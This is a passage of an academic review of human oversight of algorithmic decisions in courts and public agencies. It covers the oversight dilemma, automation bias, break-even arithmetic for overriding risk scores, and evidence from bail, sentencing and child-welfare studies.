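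In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) report two experiments in which members of the public read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rated their fairness. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret, and Chen and colleagues think such changes might even close it. People may therefore like a human judge partly for the procedure they expect from her.

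In the studies of AI, people judged imaginary cases. Someone reading about a parole decision has less at stake than a prisoner, who might prefer whichever decision maker is more likely to release him. The experiments are evidence of public acceptance, which matters to courts that depend on people's cooperation, but they don't show whether a human decision maker protects anyone from a wrong decision.

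People can prefer human judgement even when it is much less accurate and its errors put them at risk. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, officials gave in to pressure from the community and returned to human decisions, which found defective pipes at a much lower rate. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust officials and their technology.

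A public agency could also take advantage of Martin and Waldman's finding by adding a human who makes the public more comfortable but has no effect on the decision. A friendly clerk with no access to the file could listen to a claimant for half an hour and then send out the refusal. An official the claimant never hears of might instead notice the miscounted insurance payment and correct it before the claimant receives a letter.

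## The overseer's dilemma between following and overriding

To catch the miscounted insurance payment, an official has to disagree with the software about that claim and agree with it about the many claims it gets right. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that they are bad at this. His article supplies most of the material for a dilemma, which we can reconstruct as an argument:

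1. An overseer either follows the system's output or departs from it.
2. If she follows it, the result is the one the system would have produced without her, so in fact the system has decided.
3. If she departs from it, the result depends on her own judgement, which may bring back the errors, inconsistency and bias that the agency bought the system to reduce.
4. Overseers can't reliably tell which outputs are wrong.
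5. So an agency can't rely on human oversight to improve its decisions.

Premise 2 seems unfair to a judge who reads the whole file, agrees with the recommendation and orders detention. She has done her job, even if the result is the same. But her reading protects the defendant only because she would have released him if the file had pointed the other way. Her checking improves results only through the cases in which she departs from the output, so everything depends on whether she picks the right ones. If premise 4 were false, there would be no dilemma. (The argument doesn't touch the reasons for human judgement that hold whatever the result.)

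Koulu likewise calls EU policymakers' focus on human control insufficient and misguided. She finds that lawyers want both to restrain discretion as arbitrariness and to protect it as a freedom, a tension related to the dilemma but much older than computers. Green draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to individuals. They are supposed to treat everyone alike under the rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, and the more they do of one, the less they can do of the other.

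Evidence could settle premise 4 for a particular tool in a particular court, but it can't settle how much equal treatment a court should give up so that a judge can consider a hospital stay. Someone who complains that human oversight doesn't work may be raising either issue, and each needs a different answer.

### Why overseers tend to follow

In 1951 Fitts drew up a list that divided tasks between humans and machines. Such lists later got the nickname MABA-MABA, from "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues see some truth in them. Algorithms are fast and consistent but can fail when a situation changes slightly, whereas a human driver will steer around a kangaroo at night even if she has never seen one. Their "MABA-MABA trap" is the belief that lawmakers can make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human. A human and a machine working together form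 a new system, which has problems that neither has alone.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the crash from the official accident report. The software could not classify someone as a pedestrian away from a crossing, and spent about four seconds labelling the person as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. A human would have recognised a pedestrian at once, so on a Fitts list the employee at the wheel was the right complement to the software. But the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing anyone, and the employee was looking down, allegedly at a phone. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact. A judge has far more time, but a court can make the same mistake of relying on a human strength without asking whether the job lets anyone use it.

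Agencies often adopt a computer because they think its judgements are better than their staff's, and then ask the same staff to say when it is wrong. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and described such problems as "ironies of automation". *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) applies her analysis to algorithms that help people decide. Her point is strongest when the overseer has only the information the machine has. A bail judge who knows about a hospital stay that the tool doesn't take into account doesn't have to be better at prediction than the tool to correct it.

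Bainbridge also noted that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. This finding applies less to a bail judge, who sees a new defendant every few minutes, than to a benefits official who spends whole afternoons confirming refusals that are nearly always correct.

A slower problem is that people lose skills they don't use, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could substitute for practice that includes feedback. A judge who estimated risks herself for twenty years may be suspicious of an odd score, but her successor, who has always had a score, has less to compare it with. If this is right, oversight may work best in a system's first years and get worse long after any trial period has ended.

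Drawing on research in psychology, Green describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, the overseer fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the judge doesn't ask about the missed hearings because nothing on the screen marks them as doubtful. In a commission error, she follows the output despite evidence against it, as when she orders detention even though the hospital's letter is in the file. According to Zerilli and colleagues, experts are as prone to such complacency as novices, and it gets worse as the system gets more reliable, because people watch a system less closely when they trust it. Training doesn't cure it, and neither does adding another reviewer, since people who share a task tend to put in less effort. Some evidence suggests that people do better when they have to answer for their accuracy, though the researchers who reviewed it thought it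 inconclusive.

The law can also push people towards following the algorithm. Crootof and colleagues report a prediction that once medical software performs well enough, doctors who depart from it and harm a patient will be liable for malpractice. Doctors would then learn to defer to the software and, over time, lose the skill to decide without it. Judges rarely have to fear being sued over a ruling, but a judge who releases a man labelled "high risk" can foresee criticism in the press if he commits another burglary.

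An overseer who follows the system may still get the blame when it fails. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. After the Uber crash, the employee bore all the criminal liability. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. According to Green, the three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to use such an unreliable system in a city where most residents are Black.

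Chiodo and colleagues sort failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five categories, only one of which covers the failings of the human overseer. The bail examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Where the failure lies | Typical causes | In a bail court |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | Unexpected inputs, outputs or behaviour | The tool counts the same missed hearing twice |
| Process and workflow | Too little time, power or support; unrealistic expectations | The judge has forty hearings in one morning |
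| Human-machine interface | Incomplete outputs, poor design, too little training | The screen shows "high risk" but not the reasons |
| The human | Automation bias, fatigue, stress, lack of courage | The judge doesn't open the hospital's letter |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or public expectations | The press attacks judges only for releasing people |

Real failures often fit several categories. When the Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris caught fire in 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without a precise location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day there, sent a guard to check, and the guard climbed to the wrong attic. French fire alarms don't notify the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so more than half an hour passed before anyone called it. Better training for the guard would not have fixed most of these faults.

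### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green collected 41 documents that tell public authorities how humans should oversee algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern American risk assessment tools used in criminal justice and child protection. He found them by searching for recent legislation, reading academic and news articles, and looking up documents on tools that were already controversial, so the sample isn't representative of policies worldwide. It includes the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act but not the final version.

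Twenty of the documents, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, much as Article 22 does. Some, such as Kenya's, prohibit these decisions by default, while others, such as Brazil's, allow them but protect the people affected.

Fourteen of the documents emphasise human discretion, including all ten on the American tools. A Canadian directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one of the American tools to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. The county assured critics that supervisors have full discretion over which calls to investigate. It also cited the staff's willingness to use their discretion as a reason to expect few harmful side effects.

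The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that an overseer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

Green's main criticism is that research doesn't support any of these approaches. A rule against solely automated decisions doesn't affect most of the tools people protest against, because a human already makes the final decision on bail or a child's safety. Discretion doesn't help if people use it in the wrong cases. The requirements for meaningful input have the same weakness, and he cites experiments in which explanations made people trust mistaken recommendations more. But Green also mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny staff caught many of their tool's errors, and he says better research might improve oversight.

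Green also argues that oversight policies make bad tools look safe. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, the service called the algorithm a mere second opinion that a human would review. An agency that argues like this can take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame its staff when they don't. Green thinks oversight policies would make bad tools look safe even if overseers did their job perfectly. An officer who caught every false match would make a facial recognition system more accurate, which would make it harder for opponents of mass surveillance to get rid of it.

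Green finds both problems in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court hoped that risk scores would lead to better sentences, but it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that scores can't improve sentences without changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores if they can't change any. This is a strong objection to the court's reasoning about Loomis's own sentence, but a weaker one to its general rule, under which judges may consider a score but must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Those factors will often support more than one lawful sentence, and the score could help a judge choose between them.

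### The arithmetic of overriding

Numbers make it easier to see how much depends on premise 4. Suppose a bail tool recommends release or detention in 1,000 cases, and we somehow know the right answer in each. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of wrong recommendations that the judge overrides, and *f* the share of right recommendations that she overrides. There are only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision, and overriding a right one always produces a wrong decision. The share of right decisions is then

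*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

where *a*(1 − *f*) is the share of cases in which she leaves a right recommendation alone, and (1 − *a*)*h* the share in which she corrects a wrong one. The table compares three judges who use a tool that is right in 800 of the 1,000 cases, so that *a* = 0.80.

| | *f* | *h* | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
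| Rarely overrides | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10 | 8 | 802 |
| Overrides often, chooses badly | 0.10 | 0.30 | 60 | 80 | 780 |
| Overrides often, chooses well | 0.05 | 0.40 | 80 | 40 | 840 |

The judge who rarely overrides is close to the first horn of the dilemma, since she changes 18 results and improves the total by two. The other two judges override 140 and 120 recommendations. An auditor who only counted overrides could hardly tell these two judges apart, although one makes the court's results worse than the tool's alone and the other makes them much better.

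A judge improves on the tool if she corrects more recommendations than she spoils, which means that (1 − *a*)*h* must be greater than *af*. Dividing both sides by *f* and by (1 − *a*) gives the break-even point:

*h*/*f* = *a*/(1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.80, this ratio is 4. The judge has to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, because right recommendations are four times as common. The judge who chooses well has a ratio of 8, well above the required 4.

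If the tool is right 95 per cent of the time, the break-even ratio rises to 19, and the same judge now reduces the number of right decisions. She corrects 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations but spoils about 48 of the 950 right ones, which leaves about 922 right decisions, compared with 950 without her. If people also watch a reliable tool less closely, as Zerilli and colleagues report, *h* will probably fall when it needs to be higher.

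Treating frequent overrides as a sign of good oversight is therefore risky. Green notes that the Article 29 Working Party and the UK's data protection regulator both warn that if humans agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Suppose an agency made the 10 per cent override rate that Wisconsin's corrections department expected a quota for a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, even an official who spotted all 50 errors would have to override 50 correct recommendations to reach the quota of 100, leaving 950 correct decisions, the same as the tool alone.

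So far the comparison has been with a tool that decides by itself, which the law may not allow. Another comparison is with a judge who has no tool. In the earlier example, she was wrong in 25 cases out of 100, so she would decide 750 out of 1,000 correctly. All three judges in the table do better than that, including the second, who brings back some human error, as premise 3 warns. The dilemma is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that a human makes the system safe than to the claim that the system helps the human.

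The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Suppose the 1,000 recommendations are all for detention, and the court thinks that detaining someone who would have returned to court is twice as bad as releasing someone who won't. Each correction then counts double, and the break-even ratio at *a* = 0.80 falls from 4 to 2. The judge who chooses badly has a ratio of 3, so by the court's standard she now improves on the recommendations, even though her overrides prevent 60 needless detentions and lead to 80 missed hearings.

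Many legal decisions have no single correct answer. Two judges might agree that the burglary defendant has a 30 per cent risk of missing his hearing and that his hospital stay excuses one earlier absence, and still disagree about whether to detain him. If both results are lawful and reasonable, *h* and *f* have no values in his case. The judge who departs from the recommendation may make the court less consistent, but she hasn't made an error. Anyone who objects to her decision on those grounds is putting equal treatment ahead of attention to the individual, and a more accurate tool won't resolve the conflict between the two.

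Even where there are right answers, the total doesn't show who benefits. The 80 corrections might go mostly to defendants who have good lawyers, while those with overworked lawyers stay in jail because of the tool's mistakes.

### Deciding whether to use the tool at all

Green thinks the important decision is an agency's choice to use an algorithm, which is made before any case arises. He proposes replacing reliance on human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. The agency must first justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan.

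Green would ban some uses however accurate the tool is, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, public tests, the algorithm can do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement might worsen the results. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide without it. In mixed cases, humans decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Bail decisions would normally need considerable discretion, because the judge has to balance the prediction against other things.

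Green would test the combination of human and algorithm in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use it. Such tests estimate *h* and *f* before the algorithm is used in real cases. One of his models for approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use and get the city council's consent after a public meeting.

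Green's proposal would have prevented the worst purchases, and it puts responsibility on the people who make them. But judges in a laboratory know that nobody will really go to jail, so they may decide differently in real cases. Green also accepts that people's use of a tool can change over time, so he wants agencies to keep monitoring overrides. Democratic approval could also make a flawed tool look respectable, which is the same objection he raises to human oversight.

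Some critics of *Loomis* would set a stricter test. They think judges should consistently follow a tool's predictions if it predicts better than people do and its errors don't fall unfairly on some groups, though judges still have to decide what action each prediction calls for. If the tool predicts worse than people do, these critics think courts should not use it until someone improves it, because judges can't correct bad predictions case by case.

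The critics have a further objection to tools that predict what a person will do. COMPAS's fullest assessment includes matters a defendant could do nothing about, such as whether his parents separated. The Wisconsin court relied on judges to give such a score less weight, but a judge who does so still holds the separation against the defendant. The critics argue that the score should have no weight in a sentence.

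The objection about the separation is convincing, and the arithmetic doesn't affect it. The claim about accuracy is too simple, because a judge who chooses her overrides well can do better than either she or the tool alone. In the table, the judge and the tool together get 840 decisions right, compared with 800 for the tool alone and 750 for the judge alone. But a court has to know that its judges choose their overrides well, and the Wisconsin court had no evidence of that.

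### Dividing the work differently

Zerilli and colleagues would avoid the dilemma by splitting a decision into parts, giving some to the software and some to a person, and keeping each out of the other's part. Nobody would then have to check the software's answer to a question that it answers better than a person. Their example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers injuries from accidents regardless of fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent. Its new system was to check that a claim was complete, sort it by type of accident and use 12 million earlier claims to estimate whether it should succeed. The system could accept a simple claim, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, but it couldn't reject any, and staff would decide the rest.

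This software never issues a wrongful refusal, so no official has to override one. The corporation may pay some claims it shouldn't, but that harms nobody as much as a wrongful refusal would. Staff might also become suspicious of any claim the software didn't accept, in which case the software would still influence their decisions.

Bail decisions are harder to divide between tool and judge. The tool could estimate the risk and the judge could decide how much risk is acceptable, but the hospital stay affects the estimate itself. If the judge can't change the estimate, she can't use what she knows, and if she can change it, she is overseeing the tool again. Zerilli and colleagues generally want software in high-stakes decisions to be clearly better than humans at its part of the task. They make a cautious exception for tools with obvious flaws, because such flaws at least keep people alert.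 The exception applies only if the flaws are obvious, and they may not be to a judge who sees a neat bar chart with a score out of ten.

Crootof and colleagues draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices to argue that lawmakers should regulate the human and the machine as one system. For a bail court, this could mean limiting the number of hearings in a morning or changing the order in which information appears on the screen. Green reports promising results from asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval.

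The effect of such a requirement depends on which overrides it discourages. If the extra paperwork halves both *h* and *f*, the ratio between them stays the same. The judge who chooses well then makes 820 right decisions instead of 840, and the one who chooses badly makes 790 instead of 780. Paperwork that discourages all overrides equally therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of overriding. Asking the judge for her own view before she sees the recommendation might do more, if comparing the two helps her notice which cases deserve a second look.

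Chiodo and colleagues want to involve the human earlier. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation, an imaginary computer that can pause to query an outside source, and make the human that source. In "trivial monitoring" she can only stop the process. In an "endpoint action" the computer does its work and leaves the last step to her. In an "involved interaction" it queries her repeatedly, and her answers change what it does next. A bail tool of this last kind might prompt the judge for the reason the defendant missed each hearing before it calculated a score. The judge would enter the hospital stay at that point and wouldn't have to override the score later.

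Chiodo and colleagues prefer this arrangement for high-stakes decisions but warn that after a long exchange between a human and a computer, it may be impossible to say which of them caused a bad result. They compare this with British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose fibres had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay according to its share of the exposure. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might respond similarly to failures of these systems, so that the human doesn't become the scapegoat.

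Another proposal, from the legal scholar Marco Almada, is contestability by design, which means building systems from the outset so that the people affected can challenge the decisions. On the bail screen, the defendant's lawyer might see the two missed hearings next to the score, with a button to dispute either one. This could help with premise 4, because the judge would no longer have to find the errors by herself. The defendant knows about the hospital stay, and his objection gives her a reason to depart from his score that doesn't apply to the next man with five points.

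Defendants whose scores are right will also press the button to object, as Huq would point out, so the judge still has to tell good objections from bad ones. This is easier if the objection comes with a hospital record, but a lawyer who first sees the score five minutes before the hearing probably won't have one to submit.

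## What judges and officials do with algorithmic advice

Since 2019, researchers have used studies in courts, a child welfare office and online experiments to examine whether overseers can tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the work on risk assessment tools in criminal justice. They separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and what happens to decisions when judges get its advice. A good result on one question doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. For example, a tool could predict better than any judge but have no effect on decisions because judges ignore it.

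American pretrial tools predict moderately well, which leaves many mistakes for a judge to catch. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six of them, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), had values between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. Given a random pair of defendants, one who went on to offend or miss court and one who did neither, a tool with a value of 0.7 gives the first a higher score about 70 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

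Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. An older analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 studies and found that the odds of incarceration fell by 37 per cent where courts used a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this small, although it would bring a jailing rate of 50 per cent down to about 39 per cent. But more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, so a randomised trial in Wisconsin is better evidence.

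### The Dane County trial

Researchers usually compare a court's decisions before and after it adopts a tool. If the county elects a new prosecutor in the same year, her effect on decisions can be mistaken for the tool's. The trial in Dane County avoided this problem, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge at the first bail hearing received a PSA printout if the number was even and decided without one if it was odd.

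The printout gave scores for the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, calculated from age and criminal history. It also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, under which the defendant promises in writing to return and pays nothing. The judge always had other information, such as a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence lawyer added that the defendant had a job or family in the county.

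The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months. Researchers knew the tool's recommendation in all of them, including those in which the judge never saw it. The table is based on counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Without the printout (943 cases) | With the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
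| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout moved the judge's decisions towards the recommendations in about one case in 18. Even with the printout, the judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail, and the overall share of defendants who had to post it hardly changed. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but that figure matches the cases without the printout.)

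### Outcomes that nobody sees

The trial also had to establish whether the decisions got better, but researchers can't see whether a jailed defendant would have come to his hearing. They call this the selective labels problem because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can observe. They can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed some of them for a reason that isn't in the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

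The problem in Dane County is the same, except that the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond. If a defendant has to post cash bail, nobody can observe what he would have done on a signature bond.

Nobody knows what share of people would return to court on a signature bond, but random assignment should make that share about the same in each group, so it cancels out when we compare them.

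Imai and colleagues' data show how this works. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 defendants in each group. Without the printout, 487 of them came to court and 218 missed a hearing. With the printout, 484 came and 221 missed one. The printout group therefore had three more signature bonds for people who missed court. It also had three fewer for people who came, so about three more people who would have come on a signature bond must have had to post cash bail. That makes roughly six more mistakes in over 900 cases, a difference that chance easily explains. (The printout group had five more defendants, which hardly affects the result.)

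In general, let *m* be the share of a whole group that gets a signature bond and misses court, and *c* the share that gets one and comes. With 1 for the group with the printout and 0 for the group without it, the change in the error rate is

(*m*₁ − *m*₀) + (*c*₀ − *c*₁)

and researchers can observe all four quantities. The method assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, the judge told a man that a computer had rated him high risk and this discouraged him from coming back.

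Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to an updated version of the data, in which fewer defendants missed court. They found no significant change in the judge's errors on missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The tool's performance on its own is harder to assess because no group of defendants had their bail decided by the tool alone. Sometimes the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, so nobody knows whether the recommendation was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate only a best case and a worst case. Even so, they found that the tool alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. The judge's decisions are therefore preferable if one considers needless bail a serious harm.

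Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reached a more favourable view of algorithms in an earlier, much-cited study. To deal with selective labels, they used the court's random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of a similar 100, the lenient judge's 20 extra releases suggest how the defendants jailed by the strict judge would have behaved. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants whose latest offence was minor. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

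The two results are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model and simulated its choices taking effect, to estimate what a court could gain if it acted on good predictions. The PSA is a simpler tool that adds up points, and the Dane County judge was free to reject its recommendations and often did. The trial measured what one court gained from giving a judge this advice.

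*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that an earlier analysis of the trial's data covers only one judge. That judge decided cases with and without printouts, so anything the judge learned from the printouts could have carried over to the other cases and hidden part of the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data, so they present their results as an illustration of their method. The trial's final analysis is in a later report, which Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

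In a December 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from January 2020 the county would print the scores for every eligible defendant in custody. The county made this decision while the researchers still had up to two years of outcomes to collect.

### Do judges and officials follow too readily?

A high rate of agreement doesn't show that judges are following the algorithm's advice. The Dane County judge agreed with 70 per cent of the recommendations without having seen them, so most of the agreement in cases where the judge did see them was probably not obedience either. When a judge sees a recommendation and agrees with it, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it.

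Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign that judges rely too heavily on these tools, and think this should calm fears of automation bias. Some of their evidence comes from Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that judges changed their sentences in response to the assessment but still used a lot of discretion. They reported in a 2019 working paper that people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. This decline is the opposite of the growing complacency that Zerilli and colleagues describe.

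Laboratory results are less reassuring. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Sele and Chugunova summarise one of their experiments. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other humans. Sele and Chugunova had picked human estimates that almost matched the model's for each person, but students adjusted an estimate less often when it came from the model.

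The experiment is also relevant to Koulu's worry that human oversight makes algorithms more acceptable without making them better. When students had to accept whatever estimate they received, they chose the model over the humans 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by seven percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

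The evidence from courts shows that American judges don't simply hand their decisions over to risk scores, but it doesn't cover benefits offices. A bail judge gets the score along with a police report and the arguments of two lawyers, and she has to choose an order herself. An official who receives an already drafted refusal has no lawyer present to object to it. The police officers in Durham, who also worked outside a courtroom, frequently followed their tool.

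### Overrides that make things worse

Judges in Virginia departed systematically from the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges tended to be more lenient when an offender was young, married or employed, and gave longer sentences to Black offenders. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. They estimate that if judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

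Not all of these overrides are necessarily mistakes. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think his youth is a reason for a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac found in the 2019 version of their paper that full compliance would mainly have raised the incarceration of people under 23 relative to everyone else, and might also have slightly increased racial disparities. One possible reason is that Black defendants in American data are younger on average, so leniency towards the young may have offset some of their harsher treatment.

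Kentucky's bail judges also received risk scores, and Albright (2019) found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew afterwards. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes her two explanations. One is that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. If the tool mostly recommends release and those judges follow it, white defendants across the state benefit more, even if every judge treats Black and white defendants in her own courtroom alike. The other is that judges were more likely to override a low or moderate score if the defendant was Black.

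These studies can't show why a judge overrides a particular score. Experiments can control what people see, but they use people who aren't judges. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether defendants would be arrested again or miss court if released. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real defendants and estimated the probability for each. Another 732 people made similar predictions about loans.

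Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 50 per cent therefore always scores 0.75. The table gives the average scores of the predictions about the defendants.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 |
| Profile and the tool's prediction | 0.774 |
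| Profile first, then the tool's prediction after making their own | 0.782 |
| Profile and the tool's prediction, then the true outcome | 0.751 |
| The tool by itself | 0.803 |

Seeing the prediction helped, but in every version people did worse than the tool. They couldn't judge how accurate they or the tool had been, and in general they did not rely on it more when its predictions were better. In three of the five versions with a tool, they relied on it less when it did better. Explanations of the tool's predictions made no clear difference to accuracy. Green and Chen point out that the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *Loomis* expected judges to give each score the weight it deserved, which their participants could not do.

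Training overseers by showing them how their cases turned out may not work well. After learning the outcome of the first case, many participants began to predict 0 or 100 per cent, as if a defendant who came to court had never been at risk of failing to appear. This change removed almost all of the tool's benefit.

People used the tool differently depending on the defendant's race. In the simplest version, when the tool predicted a higher risk than people would have guessed unaided, they moved half way towards its prediction for Black defendants but only 12 per cent of the way for white ones. If the unaided guess was 30 per cent and the tool predicted 50, a Black defendant would end up at 40 per cent and a white one at about 32. Asking people for their own prediction first reduced this difference by about four fifths and gave the most accurate results. This is the best evidence for Green's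 later recommendation that agencies use preliminary decisions.

The students in Sele and Chugunova's study failed in a similar way, by doing less to correct the errors that mattered most. They were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust an estimate with a large error, they changed it by less.

Removing a sensitive feature from a tool may not help if the human is biased. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show this with a mathematical model. For example, a judge might believe that 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women with a certain record miss court, when the true figures are 31 and 29. A tool that ignores sex reports 30 per cent for everyone, which matches her average and gives her no reason to doubt the 20-point gap. A tool that reports 31 for men and 29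 for women contradicts her belief. If she gives her own belief and the tool equal weight, her estimates become 35.5 and 24.5, and the gap shrinks to 11 points.

Gillis and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people estimated others' scores on a maths test after seeing the average score of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates than men, although the women had done better. The difference disappeared when participants saw separate averages for men and women. The results were preliminary, and estimating maths scores is very different from deciding bail. Still, they complicate Loomis's objection that COMPAS took his sex into account, because the judge could still have considered his sex if the formula had left it out.

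### Overrides that help

The best evidence that officials can catch a tool's mistakes comes from an accidental fault in a risk score used by the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Since August 2016, hotline staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. The county later discovered that some of the data used to calculate the scores had been wrong, often showing a zero where a family did have a record. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's launch. They calculated what each score should have been and, for calls after the launch, compared it with the score that staff had seen.

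Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after its launch, probably because the agency had no capacity for more, but they chose different ones. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the call. Before the launch, staff investigated 58 per cent of the calls that would have received this label. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of labelled calls.

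The staff were especially good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then visited the families under investigation. They opened a case in more than half of those whose scores had been too low and in only 15 per cent of the others, so the staff had found families who needed help and were not just suspicious of the software.

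Staff did less well when a score was too high. They dropped 43 per cent of the calls wrongly labelled "mandatory", but also about 29 per cent of those that deserved the label. They therefore overrode wrong labels only about one and a half times as often as right ones, which is poor by the break-even ratio unless a large share of the labels is wrong. However, dropping a correctly labelled call isn't always an error. The agency may have investigated the same family the week before, for example, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that staff were supposed to consider such things.

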